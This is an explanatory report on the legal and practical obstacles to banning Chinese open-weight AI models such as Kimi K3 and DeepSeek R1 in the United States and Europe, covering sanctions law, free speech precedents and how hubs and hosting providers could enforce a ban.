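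The government argued that it was regulating business dealings, not what people watched. Both judges found that the users' videos were informational materials and that shutting down the service would regulate them at least indirectly. The rulings were preliminary, and no appeals court settled the point because President Biden withdrew the order in June 2021. He also withdrew the order on the messaging app WeChat (CM Trade Law summarises the order that replaced them).

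It is unclear how far this helps a user of Chinese weights. The judges protected the videos but were not asked whether the app's code was also informational. In the user's favour, weights are numbers in a published file, the statute covers any format, and CD-ROMs in 1994 often held software. But most of the statute's examples are things people read, watch or listen to, while weights are closer to a machine part. The exemption may protect a model's answers better than its weights, but answers generated on an American server are not imported.

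The Treasury's regulations limit the exemption to material that already exists in full when the parties make their deal. Weights posted on a hub meet that condition, but answers from DeepSeek's API don't, because they are generated after the customer orders them. If courts accepted this reading and treated weights as information, the exemption would protect downloads but not use of the API. That would matter little to a government concerned about data, but a government concerned about the model itself would lose its main tool.

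The exemption also limits what Commerce can do under the ICTS rules. During a public consultation in early 2021, some respondents asked Commerce to exclude information in the public domain from those rules. Commerce declined in December 2024, according to the Federal Register, but its refusal cannot give it a power that Congress withheld from the President. The Kaspersky order does not cover the company's training, consulting and threat reports where they are "purely informational or educational". The order doesn't explain why, but the Berman Amendment is a likely reason.

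Congress is under no such restriction. When it acted against TikTok in 2024, it passed a separate statute instead of relying on IEEPA. A statute on model weights would also avoid the exemption, but it would still face a free speech challenge.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court also narrowed IEEPA, holding 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. The government therefore cannot use IEEPA to charge Americans a duty on Chinese models. The ruling leaves in place the power to prohibit, which the statute grants expressly. The dissenters found it odd that a President could block all imports from a country but not impose even a one-dollar tariff on any of them.

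The ruling may still matter for a ban, because three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the principle that Congress must clearly authorize a power of great economic importance before a President claims it. Companies fighting a general ban on Chinese weights would certainly quote them. The government would answer that "prohibit" is clear enough. It probably would be for an ordinary foreign product, but the outcome is harder to predict for a file that thousands of American companies already hold and have altered.

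### Tornado Cash and code that nobody owns

The Treasury has tried once before to sanction published code. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared public ledger for cryptocurrency. Users deposit coins into a common pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, which hides where the money came from. North Korean hackers used it, and in August 2022 the Treasury added Tornado Cash to its sanctions list, including the programs' blockchain addresses. This made it illegal for Americans to use the programs.

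Six users sued, and in November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. IEEPA lets the government block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that owning a thing means being able to exclude others from it. It held that the programs, though useful to North Korea, were not property because nobody could exclude anyone from them. In 2020 more than a thousand volunteers had taken part in a procedure after which nobody, including the developers, could alter or remove the code.

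The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025. District judges in Texas and Florida had accepted the Treasury's view before the Fifth Circuit rejected it. The Fifth Circuit's decision binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so a company challenging a ban on weights would have good reason to sue in Texas.

Sanctions did reduce use at first. The money entering Tornado Cash fell 68 percent in the 30 days after the listing, according to the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis. The website had gone down, and companies that connected users to the programs began refusing to do so. But the effect faded, and in the first half of 2024, with the sanctions still in force, deposits reached about $1.9 billion, more than in all of 2023, according to the data company Flipside Crypto. Some of the increase reflects the price of ether, Ethereum's currency,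 which was much higher in 2024.

Anyone could follow this because the ledger publicly records each deposit. Self-hosted models leave no such record, so the Treasury could not tell whether sanctions on weights had even a temporary effect.

### Are published weights property?

If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, Americans could not pay for its API or make a contract with it. That would cause problems for large hosting providers, since Just Security reports that Kimi K3's licence requires providers above a revenue limit to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. For someone who downloaded the weights for free, the effect of sanctions would depend on whether Moonshot still has an interest in that copy.

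Published weights resemble the Tornado Cash programs in some ways. The developer can't recall them and, in practice, can't keep people from using them. But each copy is on somebody's disk, and the disk's owner can delete it, alter it or refuse to share it. Nobody had that control over the programs in the Fifth Circuit case. A copy of the weights is therefore much easier to describe as property, but its obvious owner is the American who has it, and IEEPA requires a foreign interest in the property.

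The licence is the government's best evidence of a foreign interest in a downloaded model. Commerce found a foreign interest in Kaspersky's products partly because a Russian company held the intellectual property and licensed it to users, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The ICTS rules cover an interest "of any nature whatsoever, whether direct or indirect". Kimi K3's licence sets terms for commercial use, so the company that issued it is claiming a right to exclude people who break those terms.

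DeepSeek's R1 is a harder case because DeepSeek has kept very few rights in it. The MIT licence lets anyone use, alter and sell the model for almost any purpose, as long as they keep the copyright notice. It is also unclear whether DeepSeek has a copyright to license, because American law requires a human author, and a training program produces the weights without a person choosing the individual numbers. If there is no copyright, the notice proves nothing, and it is hard to identify what interest DeepSeek still has in an American's copy.

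The more rights a developer gives up, the weaker this legal route becomes. A Chinese company that feared sanctions could release its next model with no conditions and disclaim every right in it. Its American users would have a better defence than users of a model with a restrictive licence, even if the two models were equally dangerous. The Commerce Department would presumably reply that a developer's continuing reputation or influence is an interest of some nature. A court would have to decide whether that is enough, and since 2024 courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of the statute it administers.

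### What Washington considered

Officials considered four measures in 2025, according to Axios. All four failed inside the administration, so no court ruled on them.

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List.
- The National Security Agency and the National Cyber Director's office considered a public warning about the laboratories. It would have had no legal force, but companies might have obeyed it anyway.
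- The White House considered an executive order that would have let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. No careful provider would guarantee that a model with trillions of weights was safe, so this would have been close to a hosting ban.
- In the summer Commerce circulated draft rules aimed at Chinese open-source models under its powers over supply chains, which points to the ICTS rules.

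The draft rules' legal basis was firmest for a hosting ban. Commerce could probably have attached the liability condition to an ICTS order as well, since it may set terms for transactions it would otherwise prohibit. The Entity List would have had the least effect on the weights themselves.

Several of these ideas returned after the release of Kimi K3. In late July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Uren thought it "seems certain" that some Chinese companies would go on the list. By mid-October none had been added over distillation. According to Just Security, other suggestions at the time included an IEEPA emergency declaration covering Chinese models, warning letters from financial regulators,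 disclosure requirements, and summoning companies before hostile congressional committees.

The factual basis for punishing Moonshot is in dispute. Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5, and the company denied it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that Fable 5 came out only about five weeks before Kimi K3, too late to have had much influence. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which has commercial reasons to complain of copying, also doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance.

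### The distillation bill

A proposal in Congress would create a procedure for handling such accusations. Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) described a draft by Representative Bill Huizenga in April. The full text, titled the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, appeared in June in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026).

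The text defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The developer must have bypassed access controls, used false credentials or broken terms of service that forbid such training. Officials may infer the purpose from the pattern of queries, including whether their timing matches a rival model's development. Distillation that the American owner permits is lawful.

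Commerce would have 180 days to identify the attackers and would publish their names. Within 210 days, a committee of officials would vote on Entity List designations, but only for attacks that took place after the first assessment was complete. The alleged distillation behind Kimi K3 would therefore not force a vote. It could still lead to sanctions, because Huizenga's bill would let the President use IEEPA to block companies' property for past attacks.

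The text does not expressly forbid an American to download or run the resulting model. The blocking power would cover an attacker's property, and interests in property, that "come within the possession or control of a United States person". That might include a copy on an American's computer if the developer keeps an interest in its published weights. Otherwise, the power would cover the company's bank accounts and contracts but not the file. Because the President would be acting under IEEPA, users could also invoke the Berman Amendment.

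The bill could have banned the models in one sentence but doesn't, which suggests that its purpose is to deter copying. Freezing a developer's American business may be enough to do that.

### The European power to withdraw a model

The European Union has a power written specifically for general-purpose models. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask a model's provider to restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can do this "where necessary and appropriate", whatever the model's country of origin. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

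Providers' duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026, six days after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. Providers of models on the European market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply. Providers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the act classes the model as a systemic risk.

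On paper the act goes further than anything in American law, because it includes a recall. It defines a recall of AI systems, the finished products built on models, as getting them back from the organisations that use them or disabling them. Carmakers can recall cars because they know who bought them and the owners bring them in. Moonshot has no list of the people who copied its weights from a hub or from each other, and no way to disable the files. It could delete its own uploads and change the licence for future versions.

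The power also depends on the provider complying. The Commission can fine a Chinese company, but it may have difficulty collecting the money if the company has no assets in Europe. Under guidelines from July 2025, if a developer has clearly excluded the European market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the model's provider. The Commission could then send its request to a European business instead of Moonshot. Someone who only runs the weights at home would not receive a request, because Article 93 applies to providers, and the act's duties for users exempt people acting in a purely personal capacity.

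## Whether free speech law protects model weights

A new statute would avoid the Berman Amendment but would still have to comply with the First Amendment to the Constitution, which bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. Courts have applied this protection to music, video games and flag burning, and since the 1990s to some computer code.

No court appears to have ruled on a ban on model weights. Courts have had little occasion to, since the United States has banned Chinese models only in government work. Lawyers argue instead from four cases about code and apps, and from a 1965 case about a Chinese magazine.

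### From encryption code to TikTok

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him that it was a munition and that he needed an export licence to publish it. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code, the text that programmers write, to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. It therefore held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, and these rules gave officials unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for decisions and allowed no appeal to a court.

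The government had argued that the First Amendment did not apply because source code can control a computer. The majority replied that code does not lose protection just because it has some functional use. But they did not hold that all software is expressive, and in a footnote they declined to give an opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. (Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, write that the court refused to protect object code, but the court left the question open.) In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but they never decided it. The opinion therefore has no legal force, though other courts have borrowed its reasoning.

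The Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) has legal force. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code regardless of what the program does, but that judges should consider the program's function when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

The Sixth Circuit described a test called intermediate scrutiny, which a law passes if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Courts use this test for content-neutral laws, which apply regardless of the message. A law that targets speech because of its message faces strict scrutiny, under which the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Most laws fail that test. The government had just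 changed the encryption rules, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether the rules passed either test.

In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit ruled against Eric Corley, whose hacker magazine had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks the copy protection on DVDs. The court agreed that code can be speech and called how easily people can understand it "irrelevant", since a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel. But it distinguished a program, which can act at the click of a mouse, from a recipe, which does nothing until a cook understands it. The court treated the order against Corley as a restriction on what DeCSS did, applied intermediate scrutiny, and upheld the ban on his posting the program or linking to it.

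The most recent of the four cases, *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), concerned a law that barred companies from distributing, maintaining or updating the TikTok app in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It used intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law solely as a way to stop China from collecting the personal data of 170 million American users. The government had also argued that China could secretly change what users saw. The Court did not decide whether this second reason was content-neutral, because it concluded that Congress would have passed the law over the data alone.

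Two parts of the ruling would help a government that wanted to ban a model. Congress may single out a company because a foreign adversary controls it, without automatically facing strict scrutiny. Courts should also respect Congress's predictions about what the adversary might do, even if the adversary has not done it yet. But the justices stressed that their holding was narrow and that a law targeting any other speaker would need separate analysis.

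According to a footnote in the ruling, foreign organisations have no First Amendment rights in what they do abroad. Moonshot built and published Kimi K3 from China, so it could not defend the model by claiming its own right to free speech. Americans who host, alter or run the model would have to challenge a ban on the basis of their own rights.

### The argument that nobody reads weights

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, makes the fullest case against protection in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He compares the source code of a toy model with its weights. A person with a basic knowledge of the programming language can follow the code, but the weights are a list of numbers that even an expert cannot interpret without running the model or analysing it with other software. He argues that people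 exchange weights so that computers can use them, and very rarely to communicate with each other.

Defenders of publication could reply that weights at least convey information about themselves. Rozenshtein answers with a comparison from Orin Kerr, another law professor, who pointed out that padlocks do too. Taking a padlock apart is the best way to learn how it works, but that doesn't make a law on padlocks a law on speech.

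Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield add in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that no human writes weights either, because an automated process sets them. The Supreme Court has treated conduct as expressive when someone intends to convey a particular message and the audience is likely to understand it. Publishing weights, which are numbers that nobody chose and nobody can read, would usually meet neither condition. Trevino and Nikolich likewise conclude in *Securing the Weights* (2026) that sharing weights is conduct, not speech.

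The facts of the encryption cases support this argument. The judges in *Bernstein* and *Junger* relied on the fact that programmers read source code and write it for each other, whereas nobody reads the 2.8 trillion numbers in Kimi K3. The law supports Rozenshtein less clearly. He would protect code only if its expressive role outweighs its functional one. The trial judge in *Junger* reasoned in much the same way about encryption, and the Sixth Circuit reversed his decision. A judge in *Bernstein* also thought that source code was mainly a tool, but he was outvoted.

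Either side can cite *Corley*. The court said that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected as such, which seems to describe weights. But it also said that code is speech if it conveys information a human can understand, and some researchers do extract information from weights, using specialised software and a great deal of computing. A court could compare this work to reading with a microscope or to dismantling Kerr's padlock, and the cases don't settle which comparison is better.

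The government might win even if a court found some expression in weights, because the court could still follow *Corley* and apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule about what the weights do. Salib and his co-authors expect such rules to survive. But they were defending a California bill that covered models that could help cause mass casualties, regardless of nationality. A ban on every Chinese model would also cover small models that read receipts, so the government would find it harder to show that the ban did not restrict far more speech than necessary.

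### Research and curated speech

In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a group of civil-society organisations and academics who argued that weights deserve protection because publishing them is part of science. As Rozenshtein recounts, they warned the Commerce Department that export controls on publication could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Researchers use published weights to check each other's results and to study how models work. *Bernstein* offers this argument some support because the judges considered how people in the field used the code. Rozenshtein answers that even if the law protects scientific data, people mainly use weights to run models.

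The argument is strongest for an American who has done research on a Chinese model. Suppose a university laboratory fine-tunes Qwen to test a theory and publishes the result so that others can check it. A ban on distributing the weights would restrict the laboratory's own scientific work. The laboratory could still publish its paper and training code, but the Ninth Circuit panel considered the restraint on Bernstein's code just as serious even though he could have described Snuffle in other ways.

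Perplexity has a different claim with R1 1776, its uncensored version of DeepSeek's model, which it named after the year of American independence. Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment applies when distributing weights itself expresses a message, as this release arguably did. He thinks the government could still restrict such a release for an important reason unrelated to the message, if the restriction went no further than necessary.

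In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024), the lawyer Michel Paradis argues that the weights of a language model are themselves a form of speech. He separates the algorithms that run a model, which are instructions, from the weights, which he regards as data. The data represent a huge collection of human writing that the developer selected. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court treated selecting and arranging other people's speech as itself expression. Paradis gives the example of two models, one trained on Fox News transcripts and the other on MSNBC transcripts. They would answer the same question very differently, and he attributes the difference to an editorial choice that the weights contain.

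Paradis answers the objection that nobody can read weights by saying that nobody can read the pits on a CD either. This fits what the judges in *Corley* said about the novel in ones and zeros. But a CD player reproduces a particular recording, whereas a model can produce sentences that appear nowhere in its training data. Paradis accepts that models transform their sources far more than a CD does and that his view is disputable, but he finds no rule in existing law that makes this difference decisive.

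Even if he is right, the argument offers less protection to Chinese models than to American ones. Moonshot's staff in China made the editorial choices in Kimi K3, so an American who did not alter the model would need to rely on a right to receive what Moonshot had edited.

### The right to receive a Chinese publication

The Supreme Court's *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) is the best precedent for a right to receive foreign model weights. A 1962 law told the Post Office to hold unsealed foreign mail that officials classed as "communist political propaganda". The Post Office sent the addressee a card and would destroy the item unless the addressee asked for it within 20 days. Corliss Lamont, an American publisher of pamphlets, sued over a detained copy of the *Peking Review*. The Court struck down the law because Americans should not have to ask the government for their mail, and because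 people in sensitive jobs would be afraid to return the card.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda* describes *Lamont v. Postmaster General* as the first case to protect listeners independently of any right of the speaker. The case is particularly useful to Americans who want a Chinese model, because their claim would not depend on Moonshot, which has no rights of its own. A ban would also be a much heavier burden than the requirement in *Lamont* to return a postcard to receive mail. However, the Court called its ground narrow, and the *Peking Review* was a magazine that Lamont could read himself, while Kimi K3 is a file that is useful only when a computer runs it.

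A user could answer that the point of running a model is to read what it produces. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) applies *Lamont* to these outputs, arguing that Americans may receive information from any source, including a machine. Courts have not generally accepted this. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide, and the company claimed free speech protection. The federal judge refused to dismiss the suit on that basis, writing that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". Barthold thinks the judge was plainly wrong, but the case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the question.

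Rozenshtein accepts that a restriction on weights may violate the rights of people who need them to use a model, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game by calling it object code. He adds that most people use models through the cloud and don't need the weights. That is a fair defense of a rule that only stops the release of files, but a poor defense of a ban that also closes the cloud services, because Americans would then have no lawful way to use Kimi. The availability of American models may not justify such a ban, since Lamont won his case even though he could have read an American magazine instead.

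### Bans that object to a model's politics

Chinese rules require AI systems to follow "socialist core values", and Paradis describes how developers remove politically sensitive material from training data. Some Americans want to restrict Chinese models because the models repeat Beijing's positions. That would be the legally riskiest reason for the government to give in court, because a law that banned a model for its answers about Taiwan would target a viewpoint and face strict scrutiny if the answers counted as speech. Even Salib and his co-authors, who see little speech in weights, agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI to criticise the government.

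The *TikTok* ruling leaves some doubt about how courts would treat hidden political influence. The Court as a whole did not decide the question, but Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" He would have been wary of the government's argument even though China was involved. In *Lamont*, Justice William Brennan had similarly rejected the idea that censorship by foreign governments could justify the United States in doing the same.

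The government could also justify a ban for reasons unrelated to a model's opinions, such as hidden flaws, an ability to help hackers, or a wish to deter unauthorised distillation. Security concerns can still overlap with political content. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was more likely to produce insecure code when given politically sensitive prompts. But insecure code harms buyers whatever their political views, and a ban based on that harm would probably count as content-neutral.

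If officials cite both security and propaganda as reasons for a ban, the records of their debates become important. In the *TikTok* case, the justices could point to a House report that dealt overwhelmingly with data collection. If a ban on model weights followed months of speeches about Communist propaganda, it would be harder to argue that Congress was concerned about software security.

The government could win even under strict scrutiny. In the *TikTok* case, the appeals court assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law, before the case reached the Supreme Court. The appeals court had years of evidence about one company's data practices and its failed negotiations with the government. Nobody has published a comparable record on self-hosted weights.

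### How each kind of ban would fare

A procurement ban is the safest under free speech law because the government is choosing its own tools. Barthold, who opposes almost every other restriction on AI outputs, says a 2025 executive order against "woke AI" in federal agencies "just might be constitutional" for this reason. Courts have also given governments wide latitude over their own equipment. In December 2023 a federal judge in Texas upheld the state's ban on TikTok on government devices, although academics at public universities said it stopped them from studying the app.

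The ban is harder to defend against a free speech challenge if it also covers contractors' other work. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government could not require groups receiving its AIDS funding to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. That case was about a statement of belief, so it is only a loose comparison. Section 1532 largely avoids the problem because it covers contractors' use of DeepSeek only in performing Pentagon contracts.

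A hosting ban resembles the TikTok law, since both stop American companies from supplying a Chinese product. The resemblance is close if the ban covers DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China, but much weaker if it covers an American provider that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers. That provider sends DeepSeek no data, and keeping Americans' data from China was the only interest the Supreme Court accepted in the *TikTok* case. The government would need to prove a different danger. *Corley* helps the government by allowing restrictions on distributing code because of what the code does. But the danger of DeCSS, the program in that case, was obvious because its whole purpose was to unlock DVDs, whereas most people use DeepSeek for ordinary work.

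The TikTok law also gave the company a way to stay. The justices called it a "conditional ban", which would end if ByteDance gave up control. Congress could copy this by letting providers host a Chinese model once it had passed a security test. But if courts treated weights as speech, a system that let officials refuse permission for any reason or delay without limit would have the faults the judges found in *Bernstein*. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for AI models could survive if the law included enough procedural safeguards. Such a system would probably need published criteria, a short deadline for decisions and quick access to a court.

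A ban on use would be the most vulnerable to a free speech challenge. The Supreme Court noted that the TikTok law did not regulate the users who had sued, whereas a use ban would penalise people for what they run on their own computers. The closest precedent is *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Court overturned a man's conviction for having obscene films at home, even though the state could have punished someone for selling them. Barthold relies on the case but admits that it is partly about the privacy of the home. It would therefore help a hobbyist running Qwen on a laptop more than a company running it in a data centre. The Court later refused to extend the ruling to images of child sexual abuse, so a government can forbid private possession in extreme cases.

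A general use ban would also be hard to defend under intermediate scrutiny because it would cover journalists who test how a Chinese model censors history and people who run one on a computer with no internet connection, where the government's interest in protecting networks is weak. Exceptions for research and offline use would help, but they would make the ban harder to enforce. If courts held that neither weights nor their outputs were speech, the government would only have to show a rational purpose. Few of the scholars take that position, and Rozenshtein's exception for users applies most directly to this kind of ban.

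### Countries with weaker limits

Outside the United States, a government may have much more freedom to ban a model. China already decides which models the public may use, partly on political grounds. British judges can declare that an act of Parliament violates human rights but cannot strike it down. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to receive information "regardless of frontiers", but governments may limit that right for national security if the limit is proportionate. The European Union banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik in March 2022, and its General Court upheld the ban on RT's French channel that July. The judges reviewed the channel's coverage of the invasion of Ukraine and accepted its propaganda as a reason for the ban. An American court would probably have applied strict scrutiny to a ban imposed for that reason. European judges could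 therefore accept a model's political slant as one reason to ban it, though they would still ask whether a complete ban was proportionate.

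## Cutting off downloads and hosting

Even if a ban survived in court, somebody would have to carry it out. There may be several companies or none between Moonshot in Beijing and an American who uses Kimi K3, and any such companies differ in what they can see and stop.

| Point on the route | Who could receive an American order | What they can see | What users could still reach |
|---|---|---|---|
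| Developer | Nobody within easy reach, if the developer is in China | Customers of its own app and API | Every copy already published |
| Model hub | The hub's owner, such as Hugging Face | Internet addresses, some account names, download counts | Chinese hubs, mirrors, old copies |
| Mirror or peer-to-peer copy | The operator or sharer, if officials can find one in the country | Internet addresses of downloaders | Other mirrors and sharers |
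| Cloud marketplace | The cloud company | Who buys and what they pay | The hosting provider's own website |
| Hosting provider | The provider | Which model each customer uses, and how much | Providers abroad, the developer's API |
| Rented chips | The data centre company | The customer, the number of chips, the volume of traffic | Chips abroad, or the customer's own |
| Private machine | The user | Everything | The copy, until the user deletes it |

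### Hubs, mirrors and peer-to-peer copies

Hugging Face is an American company, so the US government could order it to remove a model, perhaps under the ICTS rules. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, suggests a milder use of those rules, in which the Commerce Department would require hubs to document where models come from and scan them for known signs of tampering.

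Hugging Face could delete Moonshot's own page in minutes, but it would then have to look for reposts. On one such page, *Kimi K3*, an account with no apparent link to Moonshot has reproduced the model's description. A search for the name would find that page but miss a copy under another name. Finding such a copy would take the kind of testing described in the next section.

A hub also has less information about its visitors than an online shop does. Anyone can download most public models without an account, so the hub gets little more than an internet address. Fedasiuk reports more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, but one company's servers may download the same files hundreds of times, so nobody can work out the number of users from that figure.

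Moonshot AI's model page, *Kimi K3*, links to both Hugging Face and ModelScope. Alibaba runs ModelScope in China, where an American removal order has no force, and the United States has no general system for blocking foreign websites. Fedasiuk counts "dozens of mirrors and third-party platforms" that offer DeepSeek and Qwen. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* also mentions torrents, which let users share files directly with each other, with no central server to shut down. Investigators can join a public torrent and record the internet addresses of the people sharing it, as film studios have done for years, but this doesn't help them detect someone copying the files from a colleague's disk.

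Kimi K3's size does little to prevent copying. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to *Kimi K3* by GMI Cloud, a company that rents out chips. They can be downloaded in about three and a half hours at a gigabit per second and fit on a single two-terabyte drive.

### The LLaMA leak of 2023

The one well-documented attempt to pull back leaked weights involved LLaMA, the first of Meta's Llama models. Meta announced it on February 24, 2023, gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, and barred commercial use in the licence. On March 3, someone released the weights as a torrent and posted the link on the message board 4chan.

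Three days later Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies that users had uploaded, and Hugging Face did so. On March 20 Meta sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site for sharing code, about a program that fetched the weights from a mirror. GitHub took the program down the next day. Both companies complied promptly, but the weights were still easy to find. The four versions of LLaMA had about 117 billion parameters in total. At 16 bits per parameter, they took up roughly 235 gigabytes, which a home connection could download overnight. By March 10 the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published free software that ran the smallest version on a MacBook at 4 bits per parameter.

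Businesses were more careful than hobbyists. Several groups spent that spring building substitutes that companies could lawfully use. The American data company Databricks released Dolly 2.0 in April, and the RedPajama project began to rebuild LLaMA's training data from public sources. Nobody knows how many companies quietly used the leaked weights, but the work put into substitutes suggests that the licence deterred some of them. Meta largely solved the problem in July by releasing Llama 2 on terms that allowed most commercial use.

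Meta owned the model it was trying to remove, so it could send copyright notices. An American regulator would not have that option with Kimi K3, because Moonshot wants its model to spread and has published the weights with permission to copy them.

### China's block on Hugging Face

China has gone further than Meta could by blocking the hub, Hugging Face. During 2023 the site became unreachable from the mainland without a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country. The news site Semafor reported the block that October, and the Chinese government does not appear to have explained it.

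Chinese developers kept using foreign open models despite the block on Hugging Face. Mirrors inside China copy files from the site, and ModelScope carries Meta's Llama. In January 2025, more than a year into the block, DeepSeek released versions of Llama that it had trained on R1's outputs. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that some people in China have also allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes, although the licence explicitly forbids it. Chinese developers, including Moonshot, still publish on Hugging Face as well.

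China's block is only partial evidence about a ban on weights, because China blocked a website without outlawing the models on it. ModelScope can offer Llama openly, whereas anyone who ran an American mirror of banned Chinese models would be breaking the law and have to hide or move abroad. On the other hand, China has the most elaborate internet filtering in the world, and the United States would start with almost none. I expect an American block on a foreign hub would inconvenience students and small companies for a few weeks and have little effect on anyone determined to get the weights.

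Beijing puts more of its effort into regulating services. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover products built on either open or closed models, and Özcan and colleagues describe them as mainly concerned with issues such as content control and users' rights. A developer in China can experiment with Llama privately, but a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public is responsible for the chatbot's output.

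### Marketplaces and hosting providers

Most business customers never handle the weights. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported on July 30, three days after the weights came out, that customers of Microsoft's cloud could use the model. Microsoft handles purchasing, identity and billing, while the hosting provider Fireworks AI runs the model. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *FW-Kimi-K3*, calls the service a "Non-Microsoft Product" and warns that customers' data will leave Microsoft's systems. Just Security found that Microsoft's documentation leaves customers to evaluate the safety of such models.

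An order to Microsoft would remove one convenient way to buy access, but customers could still go directly to Fireworks. An order to Fireworks would end both routes. The provider is also much better informed, because it has to know which model each customer is using to bill them correctly. It needs this information even if it keeps no prompts, as Fireworks AI promises on its page *Kimi K3*. On the same page, Fireworks advertises US-only access for regulated industries, so the provider can evidently also control where the model runs.

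Providers are easy to find, and an official could list most of them in an afternoon. Together AI announced a partnership with Moonshot to serve Kimi models. The chipmaker NVIDIA began offering Kimi K3 as a trial service on August 20 (NVIDIA, 2026), and in mid-November DeepInfra listed prices for it about 5 percent below Moonshot's own (DeepInfra, 2026).

After an order, customers could turn to providers in other countries or to Moonshot's API. Just Security notes that the ICTS rules could also stop American companies from sending traffic to Chinese APIs. Customers could still use a provider in a country such as Singapore, and Fedasiuk warns that intermediaries can pass requests along. According to Tom's Hardware, an individual can get round a block on DeepSeek's website with a VPN, although missing apps and payment restrictions still have some effect. A company would find this harder because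 its accounts would show a monthly bill from a foreign provider, which is difficult to explain if the service is illegal.

Fedasiuk thinks a complete ban would be unenforceable, but he would use the powers behind the connected-vehicle rule to make models on American clouds pass minimum safety tests. Many Chinese models would fail them. The two positions are consistent because he accepts that people can get the files elsewhere but objects to American companies helping to distribute them. He worries that such rules could push developers towards providers in China that screen nothing, and the developers' prompts would then go to China too.

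### The contract behind Kimi K3

DeepSeek's licence for R1 imposes almost no conditions on hosting providers. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 is stricter for companies that sell "Model as a Service", meaning that they let outsiders run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If such a company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, the company must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially.

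The threshold counts all of a company's revenue, including what has nothing to do with Kimi. Amazon therefore could not avoid it by putting the service in a small subsidiary. But the licence leaves out several groups:

- companies that build the model into a particular feature of a finished product
- companies that only relay requests to a model somebody else hosts
- anyone who gets the model through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners"
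- companies of any size that use it internally, without making the model or its outputs available to others.

The exception for relays may explain how Microsoft could list Kimi K3 within days, since Fireworks hosts the model. Microsoft would need an agreement with Moonshot to host it directly. Reuters reported on August 26 that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and wanted up to 30 percent of the revenue from Kimi K3 services (*Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3 revenue*, The Jerusalem Post). Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud companies, according to Reuters' unnamed sources.

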